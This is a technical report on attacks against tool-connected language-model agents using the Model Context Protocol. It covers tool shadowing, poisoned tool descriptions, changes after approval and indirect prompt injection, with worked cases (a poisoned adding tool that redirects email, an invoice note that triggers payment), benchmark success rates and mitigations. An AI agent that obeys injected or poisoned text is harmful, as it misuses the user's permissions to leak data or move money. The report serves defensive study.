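# Six Attack Categories for Tool-Connected Language Model Agents: Impacts, Mitigations and Overlaps

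## How a tool-connected agent works and what the matrix compares

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads its input, chooses a tool, receives the result and continues until the task is finished. The tools are functions in other software, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or paying an invoice. They make the agent useful, but they also let an attacker get text in front of a model that can use the user's permissions.

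The dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that developers previously had to connect each service by hand, with its own login and error handling. By July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 950 servers in the company's own directory. Agents with hand-built tools face most of the same attacks as those using MCP, because they also read outside text and hold a user's permissions.

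### Host, client and server

MCP divides the work among hosts, servers and clients. The host is the application the user sees, such as a desktop assistant or a coding tool. It runs the model, holds the user's permissions and passes on tool calls. A server is a program, often from a third party, that offers tools to the host. For example, one server might provide calendar tools and another mail tools. A client is a connector inside the host that communicates with exactly one server, so a host connected to three servers runs three clients.

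The host does most of the security work. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces policy, handles consent and keeps the full conversation, while each server receives only the information it needs and cannot see into the other servers. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, also places the approval step at the host, which can hold back a file deletion until the user agrees.

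This separation applies between programs but not inside the model. The host combines material from every server into the context, the text the model reads at one step: instructions, tool definitions, documents, tool results and memory. A calendar server cannot look into the mail server, but a sentence it returns ends up in the same context as the mail tool's description. Attacks that cross from one tool to another depend on this shared context.

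Older security papers, such as the one by Hou and colleagues, describe an earlier version of the Model Context Protocol that kept a lasting connection between client and server. The July 2026 version removed sessions, and each request now carries its own credentials. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a half-filled shopping basket, returns an identifier, which the model passes back on the next call. Because the identifier sits in the model's context with everything else, under the protocol's guidance on tools, servers that authenticate their callers should check the caller's authorization on every call and not treat the identifier as proof of it.

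### One request from start to finish

Suppose there is no attack and a user types, "Move Thursday's meeting with the client to Friday and tell them." The host has three servers: a calendar, a mailbox and a small time-zone converter that the user found online.

The host first requests a list of tools from each server. The server returns a definition of each tool, consisting mainly of a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the parameters the tool accepts. The server's author writes these definitions, and may not be the company behind the service. For example, Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, dates an unofficial Google Calendar server to December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own calendar tools.

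Next the host assembles the context. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives the order for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: a system message, the tool definitions, standing instructions, facts about the user's environment, and finally the user's request. In an assistant that works the same way, the time-zone converter's description comes before the user's request about the meeting.

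The model now requests a tool call to look up Thursday's events. The host, not the model, makes the call, using the credentials that the user granted when setting up the calendar. It then appends the result to the context and runs the model again. The result includes the event's notes, which the client wrote when sending the invitation. The model then requests the change to Friday. It searches the mailbox for the client's address, and the search returns a thread containing whatever the client and anyone else on it have written. The model drafts a message and requests a tool call to send it. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a reply to the user. If the host has a memory feature, the agent may also save a note that this client prefers Fridays, which the host will load into later tasks.

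| Step | Whose text can enter | Authority in use | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load tool definitions | The author of each server | None yet | Possibly a cached tool list |
| Read the event | Anyone who can send an invitation | Reading the calendar | Nothing new |
| Move the event | The calendar server, in its reply | Changing the calendar | The new time, for everyone invited |
| Search the mail | Anyone who can send the user mail | Reading the mailbox | Nothing new |
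| Send the message | The mail server, in its reply | Writing in the user's name | A message the user cannot take back |
| Save a note | Indirectly, anyone whose text shaped the note | Writing to memory | The note, in every task that loads it |

The second column lists where untrusted content enters the context. Untrusted content is any text there that someone other than the user or operator could have written. The model receives it in the same stream as the user's request, and no software barrier keeps a line in an invitation from influencing the next tool call. Codex attaches a role to each message to rank how much weight it should carry, but such a ranking works only as well as the model has been trained to follow it.

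Authority has a similar weakness, because the calendar service can check that the credentials are valid but not whether the user's sentence or somebody else's led to the call. The host's own containment does not always help either. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, so MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. The MCP specification recommends but does not require that a person be able to deny any tool call.

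Agents tend to read first and act later, which makes both problems worse because they do their most consequential work when their context already holds the most text from other people. In benchmark runs of several configurations in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), reading and searching made up roughly 60 to 80% of tool calls in the first quarter of a run and almost none in the last, when writing and executing made up 80 to 100%. One model kept a more even mix throughout.

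### Why descriptions matter before any tool runs

The model picks tools by reading their definitions, so the wording of a definition can affect the agent even if the tool never runs.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how strong this influence is. They took tasks from a public benchmark that each needed a single tool, gave the model two copies of that tool, and rewrote the description of one copy while leaving its function alone. With the most effective rewriting, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B correctly used the rewritten copy more than ten times as often as the original. Even position in the list had a large effect. Given two copies with the same description, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second at all. (The researchers ran each pair in both orders to cancel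 this out.)

Both models are old, and the ratios for newer ones may well differ. But the mechanism is still part of the design. MCP tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own understanding of the situation. The specification directs clients to distrust annotations, which are a server's claims about how its tool behaves, unless they trust the server. A tool's description is harder to ignore, because the model needs it to know what the tool is for.

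Names are not reliable identifiers either. A tool's name has to be unique only within its own server, so two servers can each offer a tool called "search". Even the servers' names may be the same, and the host is responsible for telling them apart.

### From reading to acting

An agent that can only read can still leak information or mislead users, but it cannot take actions such as rescheduling a meeting. Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, sorted 177,436 public MCP tools into perception, reasoning and action tools. Action tools, which change something outside the agent, accounted for 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026.

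That is a large shift, but downloads count installations, not tool calls, and Stein treats one download of a server as one use of every tool on it. About 90% of the downloads were of software development and IT servers. Only 36% of published tools are action tools, so the shift is more in what people install than in what is published. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, repeat the 65% as a share of all tools, which is a much stronger claim. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), an analysis of Codex usage, gives some evidence that the shift is spreading beyond programmers. The number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest outside the original audience of software developers.

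### The six categories

The meeting request is enough to illustrate all six.

- In tool shadowing, a tool definition changes how the agent uses another, trusted tool, or passes for that tool, as when the time-zone converter's description alters what the agent does with the mail tool.
- In injection, the agent treats untrusted content as an instruction, for example the notes in the client's invitation.
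- Exfiltration is private data leaving the system for someone not entitled to it, such as a mail thread going to a stranger.
- Privilege escalation is the agent acting with more authority than the user or task called for, to an attacker's benefit, as when a request about one meeting ends in a change to who can see the whole calendar.
- Denial of service makes the agent or its tools unavailable, slow or ruinously expensive, perhaps by keeping the agent searching the mailbox without end.
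- State corruption is a harmful change to what outlasts a task, meaning memory, configuration, files or records, and a false note about the client's preferences would count.

Other researchers classify these attacks differently. Acharya and Gupta sort 23 kinds of attack into seven categories, use "tool shadowing" only for look-alike tools, and do not list denial of service. Gaire and colleagues include resource exhaustion. Some of this report's six categories are causes and others are effects, so a single incident can belong to several.

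### Four questions for each category

The six attack categories are very different, so the matrix compares them on the same four points: what the attacker must control, what happens inside the agent, what harm results, and where someone can stop the attack.

To carry out an injection through the calendar invitation, an attacker needs only an account that can send invitations. The model reads the event's notes and treats them as a request from the user. The harm depends on the agent's other tools. For example, the agent could email people the user never meant to contact only if a mail server is attached. To stop the attack, the host could screen the notes before they enter the context, a better-trained model could ignore them, the host could hold the outgoing message for approval, or the mail server could refuse unfamiliar recipients.

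The last question has received the least research. *MCP-DPT* (2026) compares six representative works on MCP security and finds that all of them concentrate on attacks and none organizes threats by where a defense must be placed. This is a serious gap for someone running an agent, because knowing that an attack works does not tell them whether to change the host, the server or the model.

### Describing harm and measuring success

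Security engineers usually describe harm in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to the data can see it, and it is lost when a mail thread reaches a stranger. Integrity means that data and actions stay as the people in charge of them intended, and it is lost when a meeting is put on the wrong day. Availability means that the system works when its users need it, and it is lost when an agent gets stuck in a loop. Gaire and colleagues apply the same terms to MCP and note that each kind of harm can also occur without an attacker, for instance when a model misreads a parameter or repeats a call indefinitely.

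The terms don't cover whether anyone can undo the damage. The user can move a meeting back but cannot unsend the email. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that Anthropic found most agent actions are low-risk and reversible, and that messages to outside recipients are among the tiny fraction that are not.

Testers usually measure how often an attack works by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. Suppose they send an agent 200 hostile invitations, each meant to make it forward a mail thread, and the agent complies 30 times. The attack success rate is 30/200, or 15%. They then add a mitigation, which is any measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack or repairs its damage, and repeat the test. If 8 attempts now succeed, the rate falls to 4%.

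Even a 4% success rate can be dangerous, because an attacker can easily send many invitations. If attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker who sends 50 has a chance of 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, about 87%, of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent (a filter that catches one message will probably catch its copy), so the true figure could be much lower, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure. Small tests can also mislead, since zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of nearly 14%. The rate also means little without the share of honest tasks that the agent still completes, because an agent that refuses every tool call scores zero.

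Success rates from different studies are especially hard to compare. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) lists rates from eight papers published between 2023 and 2025, ranging from at least 50% for injections adapted to get past defenses to 100% for a backdoor. The attacks had different goals and targeted different systems, and some of the attackers had far more access than a person who can only send an invitation. These rates therefore don't show that the backdoor is twice as dangerous as the injections.

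## Tool shadowing: when one tool changes how another is used

Tool shadowing takes two forms. In cross-tool shadowing, a malicious tool's description changes how the agent uses a trusted tool from another server. In look-alike shadowing, a malicious tool passes for a trusted one. Both require the attacker to have a server in the user's host, usually because the user installed it. They otherwise work differently, so a mitigation that stops one may have no effect on the other.

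### Two meanings and two neighboring terms

The security company Invariant Labs used "shadowing" for the cross-tool attack in an early account, *MCP Security Notification* (2025). The same month, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted a broader definition, in which a malicious server can "override or intercept" calls to a trusted one. That definition covers both attacks, whereas Acharya and Gupta limit the term to look-alikes. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalog of 38 MCP threats, mentions "name collision" and "shadowing attack" as an example of the field's inconsistent vocabulary.

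Tool poisoning means hiding a malicious instruction in any tool's description. Cross-tool shadowing is one form of it, but a poisoned description can also affect only its own tool. For example, a calculator's description can make the agent read a private file and pass the contents to the calculator as an extra argument. A look-alike tool, by contrast, may contain no instruction. *MCP Tools*, a guide by Beretta, Carlock and Pease from the software company Elastic, describes a file reader that is presented as a safer replacement for the standard one but skips its access checks.

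The other term, "rug pull", refers to a server replacing a harmless definition with a malicious one after the user has approved it. The new definition can be used for poisoning, shadowing or both.

| Attack | What the attacker writes | Does the agent have to call the attacker's tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-tool shadowing | A description that changes how the agent uses a trusted tool | No |
| Look-alike shadowing | A name or description that wins calls meant for a trusted tool | Yes |
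| Tool poisoning in general | Any description with a hidden malicious instruction | Only in some forms |
| Change after approval | A new definition in place of the approved one | Depends on the new definition |

### Why the malicious tool never has to run

In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) tested cross-tool shadowing with an email tool and a malicious tool that adds two numbers. The adding tool's description falsely lists the attacker's address as the real recipient of any message sent with the email tool.

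1. The host loads both tools' definitions into the context.
2. The user asks the agent to email a colleague.
3. The model picks the email tool, which is the right choice.
4. The model fills in the parameters. It would normally copy the recipient from the user's request, but the context also contains the false claim, and the model writes the attacker's address instead.
5. The host passes the call on with the user's credentials. These are valid, so the mail server sends the message.
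6. The mail server reports success, and the agent tells the user that the email has gone out.

The attack works once the model can read the adding tool's description, even if the model never calls that tool. A log of tool calls would show only one call, to a trusted tool, and a review of the malicious server's code would find a function that adds two numbers correctly. The mail server has no fault to fix either, since it sent the model's message to the address the model supplied.

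Li and Gao ran the attack in four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop) with up to three models each, five times per pairing. These runs show that the attack is feasible but are too few to estimate its success rate. It worked in most settings in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, and the one failure was with GPT-4o in Windsurf. Claude Desktop was the only host that sometimes blocked the call, with a notice that the request appeared to violate its usage policy. In other runs it displayed the notice but made the call anyway.

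By default, all of the hosts except Cline collapsed the details of a call into a short summary, so the user could see that an email had been sent but not to whom. Invariant Labs had found a similar problem in Cursor, where the agent sent every message to the attacker even if the user had named someone else, and only the arguments of the call showed this.

The harm depends on which trusted tools are connected. With a mail tool, the attacker gets private text. In Beretta and colleagues' example with a payment tool, the description of a daily-quote tool makes the agent add a small fee to every payment and divert it. This is a loss of integrity that the user may not notice for months. A look-alike tool has to run to cause harm, but then the attacker's server receives whatever the agent passes to it and writes the result that the agent reads next.

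### What the two main benchmarks measured

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran real tools and checked whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for example whether a file had changed. They altered the names, descriptions, parameters or responses of 304 harmless tools to make 405 attack tools. They combined these with 65 user tasks and six attacker goals to create about 2,000 cases, which they ran on ten models. The average attack success rate across all 12 attack types was 40.35%.

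The results for shadowing are narrower than that total suggests. To test look-alike tools, Zhang and colleagues gave a malicious tool the name of a harmless one plus a suffix. Because selecting the malicious tool does no damage by itself, they paired the name with a second attack, a fake error message containing the attacker's instruction. The combination succeeded in 14.62% of cases on average, the lowest rate of the 12 attack types. Success rates ranged from 0% for GPT-5 to 35% for Qwen3 8B.

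When they kept the fake error but replaced the similar name with a description that praised the tool, the average rose to 30.38%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rate rose from 13.75% to 55%. This fits what Faghih and colleagues found about rewritten descriptions, and it suggests that a host that checks only for similar names would miss the more effective of the two tricks.

Poisoned descriptions succeeded in 20.21% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 0% for Llama 3.3 70B to 66.89% for Claude 4 Sonnet. These descriptions told the agent to do something unrelated to the user's task, such as stopping a process on the computer. They did not change how the agent carried out the task, so these rates measure tool poisoning rather than cross-tool shadowing.

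*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing cross-tool shadowing. The researchers took 353 genuine tools from 45 live servers, added one poisoned tool at a time, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the tool call it produced. The current version has 1,348 cases, up from 1,312 in an earlier one, and covers 20 model settings. The test does not carry out the calls.

The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Wang and colleagues used three kinds of poisoned description:

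- Changing a parameter of a call that the user wanted, as in the email case, worked 46.7% of the time.
- Posing as a common function and making the agent call a different, more powerful tool when the user asked for that function worked 36.7% of the time.
- Posing as a background process that adds an unwanted call to some other task worked 26.7% of the time.

The email-style attack probably succeeds most often because little looks wrong when the agent calls the tool that the user's request needs and only one value differs. Refusals were rare for all three kinds of attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so less than 3% of the time. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction, but in 18.9% of failures the agent called the poisoned tool directly. Wang and colleagues did not count these calls as successes because they are less stealthy, so the success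 rates understate how often a description misled the model.

They also took attack texts that an older injection benchmark had placed in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the purpose-built descriptions. The model reads a description well before the step it is meant to affect, so an instruction there has to specify when it applies. A good score on an injection benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand a poisoned description.

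### How far newer models have changed the results

Both benchmarks found that more capable models were often easier to attack, apparently because they follow instructions better. In MCPTox, switching on reasoning raised the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8%. This pattern does not appear to have continued in the models of 2026.

It has not continued everywhere. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran 45 attack scenarios in July 2026 on 18 models, each through 12 setups (11 software frameworks for building agents and one direct connection to the model). The overall success rate was 22.9%. Some of their results by model were:

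| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did about twice as badly as its predecessor. How each company trains its models seems to matter more than size or release date. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as an injection but still made the harmful call.

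These figures cover many kinds of poisoning. The one scenario labeled as shadowing succeeded in 29 of 208 valid runs (13.9%), but a different wording might do much better or worse. What counted as success also varied. Only 12.1% of the successful attacks delivered the planted secret to the attacker's address. In most of the others, the agent made a harmful call, often to a dummy tool that sent nothing.

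*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares two older models with three newer ones on tools that web pages offer to agents. Of the five attacks that relied on how a tool describes itself, three were less effective on the newer models, with one falling from 35% to 17%, and two did not change. Two attacks that relied on which tools were present barely changed, at 94% and 100% on the newer models. Reading descriptions more skeptically helps little if the attacker can control which tools are available to the agent.

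### Mitigations and what each one misses

Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that deliberately checks tool descriptions before passing them to the model. They sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all five. For now, whoever sets up the agent is mostly responsible for checking the descriptions.

Users can vet a server before installing it. Li and Gao built a screening tool, MCPInspect, that checks a server's links, code and descriptions, and used it on servers from four public registries in mid-2025. It flagged 18 servers for suspicious descriptions, most of which were demonstrations. Real attacks may have been rare, or the tool may have missed some, because it looks for telltale phrases and attention-grabbing tags that an attacker can leave out. Shaikh and Montaruli tried a simple pattern scanner, which caught fewer than half of their scenarios.

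A language model can judge meaning as well as wording. Beretta and colleagues used one to flag several of their own examples, though they present this as a demonstration, not a finished product. Any inspection also goes out of date. Li and Gao found 212 listings that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts and 304 that pointed to renamed ones. A stranger could register one of the old account names and publish a different server at the same address.

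The host can store a hash of each tool definition at approval. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, and changing even one character produces a different one. The host compares fingerprints each time it loads the tools and asks for approval again if they differ. In April 2025, Invariant Labs recommended this check to catch definitions that change after approval. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares a server's definitions from one load to the next.

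Pinning a package to a specific version is a weaker measure, but it stops silent updates. According to Li and Gao, one common way of starting a server downloads the latest release every time. Pinning gives no protection when the server is on someone else's machine, because whoever runs it can change the definitions at any time. Neither measure helps if the definition was already malicious when the user approved it, or if the server changes what the tool does without changing its description.

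**Separate name spaces.** A host can tell identically named tools apart by adding the server's name as a prefix, but the prefix has to survive until the call itself. Li and Gao connected two servers with identically named email tools to Cursor, which did add prefixes. The model chose the tool from one server, and Cursor ignored the prefix and ran whichever tool came first in its list. (Cursor classified this as a functional issue.)

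The framework Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name. Shaikh and Montaruli measured a 16.6% attack success rate on it, against 23 to 26% in most of the other setups. The rule blocked scenarios that reused a trusted tool's name before they reached any model, although its designers had not meant it as a defense against poisoning. It would not catch the suffixed names in MCP Security Bench. Prefixes also don't help when the servers' own names are confusing. On the public package registry npm, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in additions such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server", and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. Namespaces do not prevent cross-tool shadowing, because in that attack the agent calls the correct tool.

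**Showing the full definition.** Users cannot object to text they never see, so Invariant Labs recommended showing them everything the model reads. Beretta and colleagues warn that a displayed definition can still contain invisible characters that the model can read. This may be a minor risk, since the one attack scenario in the July 2026 tests that used such characters failed in all 209 valid runs.

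The bigger problem is that few people will read dozens of definitions closely enough to notice one misplaced sentence. Showing users the parameters of a consequential call before it runs is probably more useful. In the email case, the user would have to check only one address before the email is sent. Users who have turned on automatic approval will not see the parameters either.

**Keeping servers out of one another's context.** Cross-tool shadowing cannot begin if the model never reads the malicious description together with the trusted tool's. A host could load only the servers a task needs, or run an unfamiliar server in a separate agent that passes back a limited result. Once the model has read the malicious description, cutting off only the server that supplied it is not enough. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally proves this for the email case, where the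 attack still succeeds because the harmful call goes to the trusted mail server.

In the same formal model, a stricter rule does work. As soon as the agent reads untrusted text, it loses every tool except the one for sending mail to the recipient the user named. Tool descriptions count as untrusted text, and the agent reads them before anything else, so the restriction applies from the start of the session. The agent can still send a single email, but the earlier request to move a meeting and tell the client would fail because it also needs the calendar. Separation is the strongest mitigation for cross-tool shadowing, but it removes some of the convenience that leads people to connect several servers to one agent.

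### Measured defenses against poisoning and shadowing

Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol*, tested three defenses separately and together. The first is a signature, which proves that nobody has altered a tool definition since its provider signed it. The second is model vetting, in which a separate language model checks each definition for hidden instructions. The third is a set of fixed rules that block known risky patterns. The researchers measured how many poisoning attempts each defense stopped with GPT-4 and how long the system took to respond.

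| Defense | Poisoning attempts blocked | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 4.83 s |
| Signed definitions | 47.0% | 5.07 s |
| Fixed rules | 51.5% | 5.47 s |
| Model vetting | 63.6% | 5.87 s |
| All three | 72.2% | 6.45 s |

Model vetting helps most. Signing adds little, as one would expect, because a valid signature on a malicious definition proves only that nobody has altered what its author wrote. Even with all three defenses, more than a quarter of the attempts got through.

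This comparison covers only poisoning. For shadowing, Jamshidi and colleagues report block rates by model: 97% for DeepSeek, 85% for GPT-4 and 75% for a model they call Llama-3.5. For changes after approval, the rates were 64%, 73% and 59%. They did not test the three defenses separately against either attack, so it is unclear how much of the blocking is due to the defenses and how much to the models. The high block rates for shadowing are also hard to reconcile with Li and Gao's results, where the email attack usually worked.

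A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to look-alike shadowing. The user asked for an urgent email to a manager, and the agent had both a genuine email tool and a malicious counterpart. With all three defenses on, the agent still chose the malicious tool in 7 to 12% of runs, depending on the prompt's wording. The system blocked the prompt in 40 to 53% of runs, a high rate for a legitimate request.

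The paper's false-alarm figures contradict each other. In one set, the models block 3 to 10% of harmless tool calls, while in another, the false-positive rates are 91 to 97%. The formula for the second set is one minus the share of harmless calls blocked, which gives the share allowed through, so the lower figures are probably correct. The difference matters because a defense that blocked nine in ten harmless calls would be useless.

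Zhang and colleagues tested a different defense, a small model trained to recognize risky tool use. Averaged over their 12 attack types, it cut the attack success rate from 40.35% to 28.69%, but the share of user tasks completed also fell, from 56.50% to 48.91%. Their combined score multiplies the share of tasks completed by the share of attacks that fail. The average score across models rose only from 33.70% to 34.88%, and GPT-5's fell from 52.99% to 46.73% because its drop in completed tasks outweighed its gain in safety.

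Neither study shows how these defenses hold up against an attacker who learns how they work, though Jamshidi and colleagues ran a limited stress test. An automated search had 50 tries at finding a prompt that would get a poisoned tool past the system. GPT-4's block rate fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, and the rates for the other two models fell by about 12 percentage points each.

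## Injection: when the agent obeys text it was only meant to read

Far more people can attempt injection than tool shadowing, which needs a malicious server inside the user's host. An injection attacker needs only a place to leave text that the agent will later read, such as the notes field of a calendar invitation. Injection has also attracted the most research. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers and found that injection and the hijacking of tool calls still dominate the field.

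Most researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, users type the attack themselves, usually to override the operator's rules. Here, "injection" refers only to the indirect kind, because its text comes from someone other than the user or operator.

Injection also differs from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules. Natanzi and Tang (2026) note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that an injection can aim to jailbreak a model, but can also steal data or misuse tools. An injected agent may not break any safety rule. Forwarding an email is harmless when the user requests it, so a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests has no obvious reason to refuse when the same request comes from injected text.

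### Why the model has no firm boundary to enforce

The name comes from an older attack on databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by customer name, and its program carelessly pastes whatever the visitor types into the database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can then change what the database does.

Programmers have a reliable fix for this, the parameterized query. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the customer's name, and the database works out the command's structure without reading the name as part of it. If the name contains a piece of a command, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name.

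A language model has no separate slot for data. It reads its context as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and computes each new token from the whole sequence. Even the markers that show where the user's message ends and a tool result begins are tokens. Nothing fixes the instructions before the data arrives. Training can make a model less likely to obey a sentence in an email, but it cannot rule this out as a parameterized query does for a database.

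Even perfect labels showing who wrote each line would not fully solve the problem, because users often want the agent to act on what it reads. If a user types, "Do what the client asks in her last email," some of the email's requests become legitimate instructions. Moving the meeting is probably fine, but sending the contract to a new address may not be. The agent still has to judge which requests the user would approve. This problem doesn't arise with databases, because nobody intends a customer's name to be a command.

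According to SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never fully solve injection inside the model, because current architectures cannot reliably separate data from instructions. Agents can also reintroduce SQL injection. If the model writes the whole database command itself, as Natanzi and Tang describe, a parameterized query cannot protect a command whose structure came from a hostile document.

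### Who can write what the agent reads

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, tickets and pages as carriers of injected instructions. These carriers differ mainly in who can write to them and how much control the attacker has over when the agent reads them.

| Carrier | Who can write to it | How the text reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
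| Web page | The site's owner, and often anyone who can post a comment or review | The agent visits the page |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | It arrives unasked, and the agent finds it when searching or sorting the mailbox |
| Support ticket or public code repository | Customers, or anyone with an account | The agent may have the job of reading every new entry |
| Document | Anyone with edit access, and whoever wrote the file before someone shared it | A user attaches it or a search returns it |
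| Tool result | The server's operator, and the authors of any records the tool returns | The agent calls the tool |

An attacker can email injected instructions to a chosen victim. A web page can reach many agents, but the attacker usually has to wait for one to visit. Planting instructions in an internal document is harder because the attacker needs an account or an employee who will upload the file, but the organization may check that file less carefully.

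Tool results are the easiest carrier to misjudge because they can contain the others. A trustworthy, well-maintained mail server still returns text written by strangers, so a host that trusts all results from approved servers also trusts everyone who can write to those servers. Natanzi and Tang suggest provenance labels and lists of approved sources, among other measures. A list of approved sources can work for an agent that consults a few reference sites, but it works poorly for a mailbox because people use email partly to hear from strangers.

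### What an obeyed instruction can change

The most visible effect of injection is an action the user didn't ask for. For example, the user asks for a summary of a page, and the agent also sends a message or deletes a file. The log then contains a tool call unrelated to the request.

A changed parameter is harder to spot because the agent makes the call the user wanted, but with a different recipient, amount or date. Wang and colleagues found this to be the most successful kind of poisoned tool description, and anyone who can get an email into the agent's context can use the same method.

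An injection can also change which branch of a conditional task the agent follows. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay an invoice if it matches the order and to ask otherwise. The invoice doesn't match, but an attacker has written in it that the mismatch has already been settled, so the agent pays. The user authorized that payment tool, that supplier and that kind of payment, so the list of calls and their parameters may look normal. Only someone who compares the invoice with the order will notice the problem.

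Sometimes the attacker changes only a decision, and the agent calls no harmful tool. An agent that compares suppliers or job applicants may recommend the one whose document contains an instruction to do so. A person then acts on the recommendation, perhaps without reading the documents. Limits on the agent's tools don't prevent this.

Tests mostly measure the more visible of these harms. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for several AI laboratories, looks for outcomes such as data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorized payments. A low score on such a test is weak evidence of whether an injection can bias an agent's recommendations.

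### How often current models obey

AgentDojo, a benchmark introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024, established a common way to test for injection. It gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in simulated settings such as a workplace and a bank. Its 629 security cases pair such tasks with hostile instructions in tool outputs. It scores the agent both on finishing the user's task and on avoiding the attacker's. Ling and colleagues group AgentDojo with benchmarks that emphasize immediate success in bounded environments. Such benchmarks can miss harm that builds up over a long task, or an injection that the agent stores and obeys later.

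Fixed tests also become less informative as models improve. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document published with the model, covered injection with one test of known attacks on connectors. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had dropped that test and another because recent models had saturated them.

The newer internal test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker. GPT-6 Astra failed on 0.21% of indirect attacks, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 0.01% of direct attacks. Other models of the same generation are weaker. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol matched Astra on direct attacks but failed on 2.87% of indirect ones. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes the same gap for the previous generation.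 The figure for direct attacks is therefore the wrong one for someone running an agent to look at.

The improvement looks smaller in an outside company's test. On 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its public competitions, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios for Astra with safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a threefold improvement. This may be partly because the two tests count results differently. Another possible reason is that OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, since a model will probably do best against the kind of attacker it was trained against.

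Anthropic's cards show how much the setting matters. The table below gives results where the number of attempts and the safeguards are both clear. The figures for Opus 4.6 and 4.8 come from VentureBeat's reports on the February and May 2026 cards, and the last row comes from OpenAI.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
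| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser | 1 | Off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser | 1 | On | 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tool use and computer use | 15 | On | 8.5% |

Opus 4.6 never failed in one setting but usually failed eventually in another, so a model's injection rate is close to meaningless without the setting.

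In the browser, safeguards cut the rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 by more than 98% with extended reasoning on. With reasoning off and safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser environments. Safeguards helped Opus 4.6 much less on a graphical desktop against an attacker with 200 attempts.

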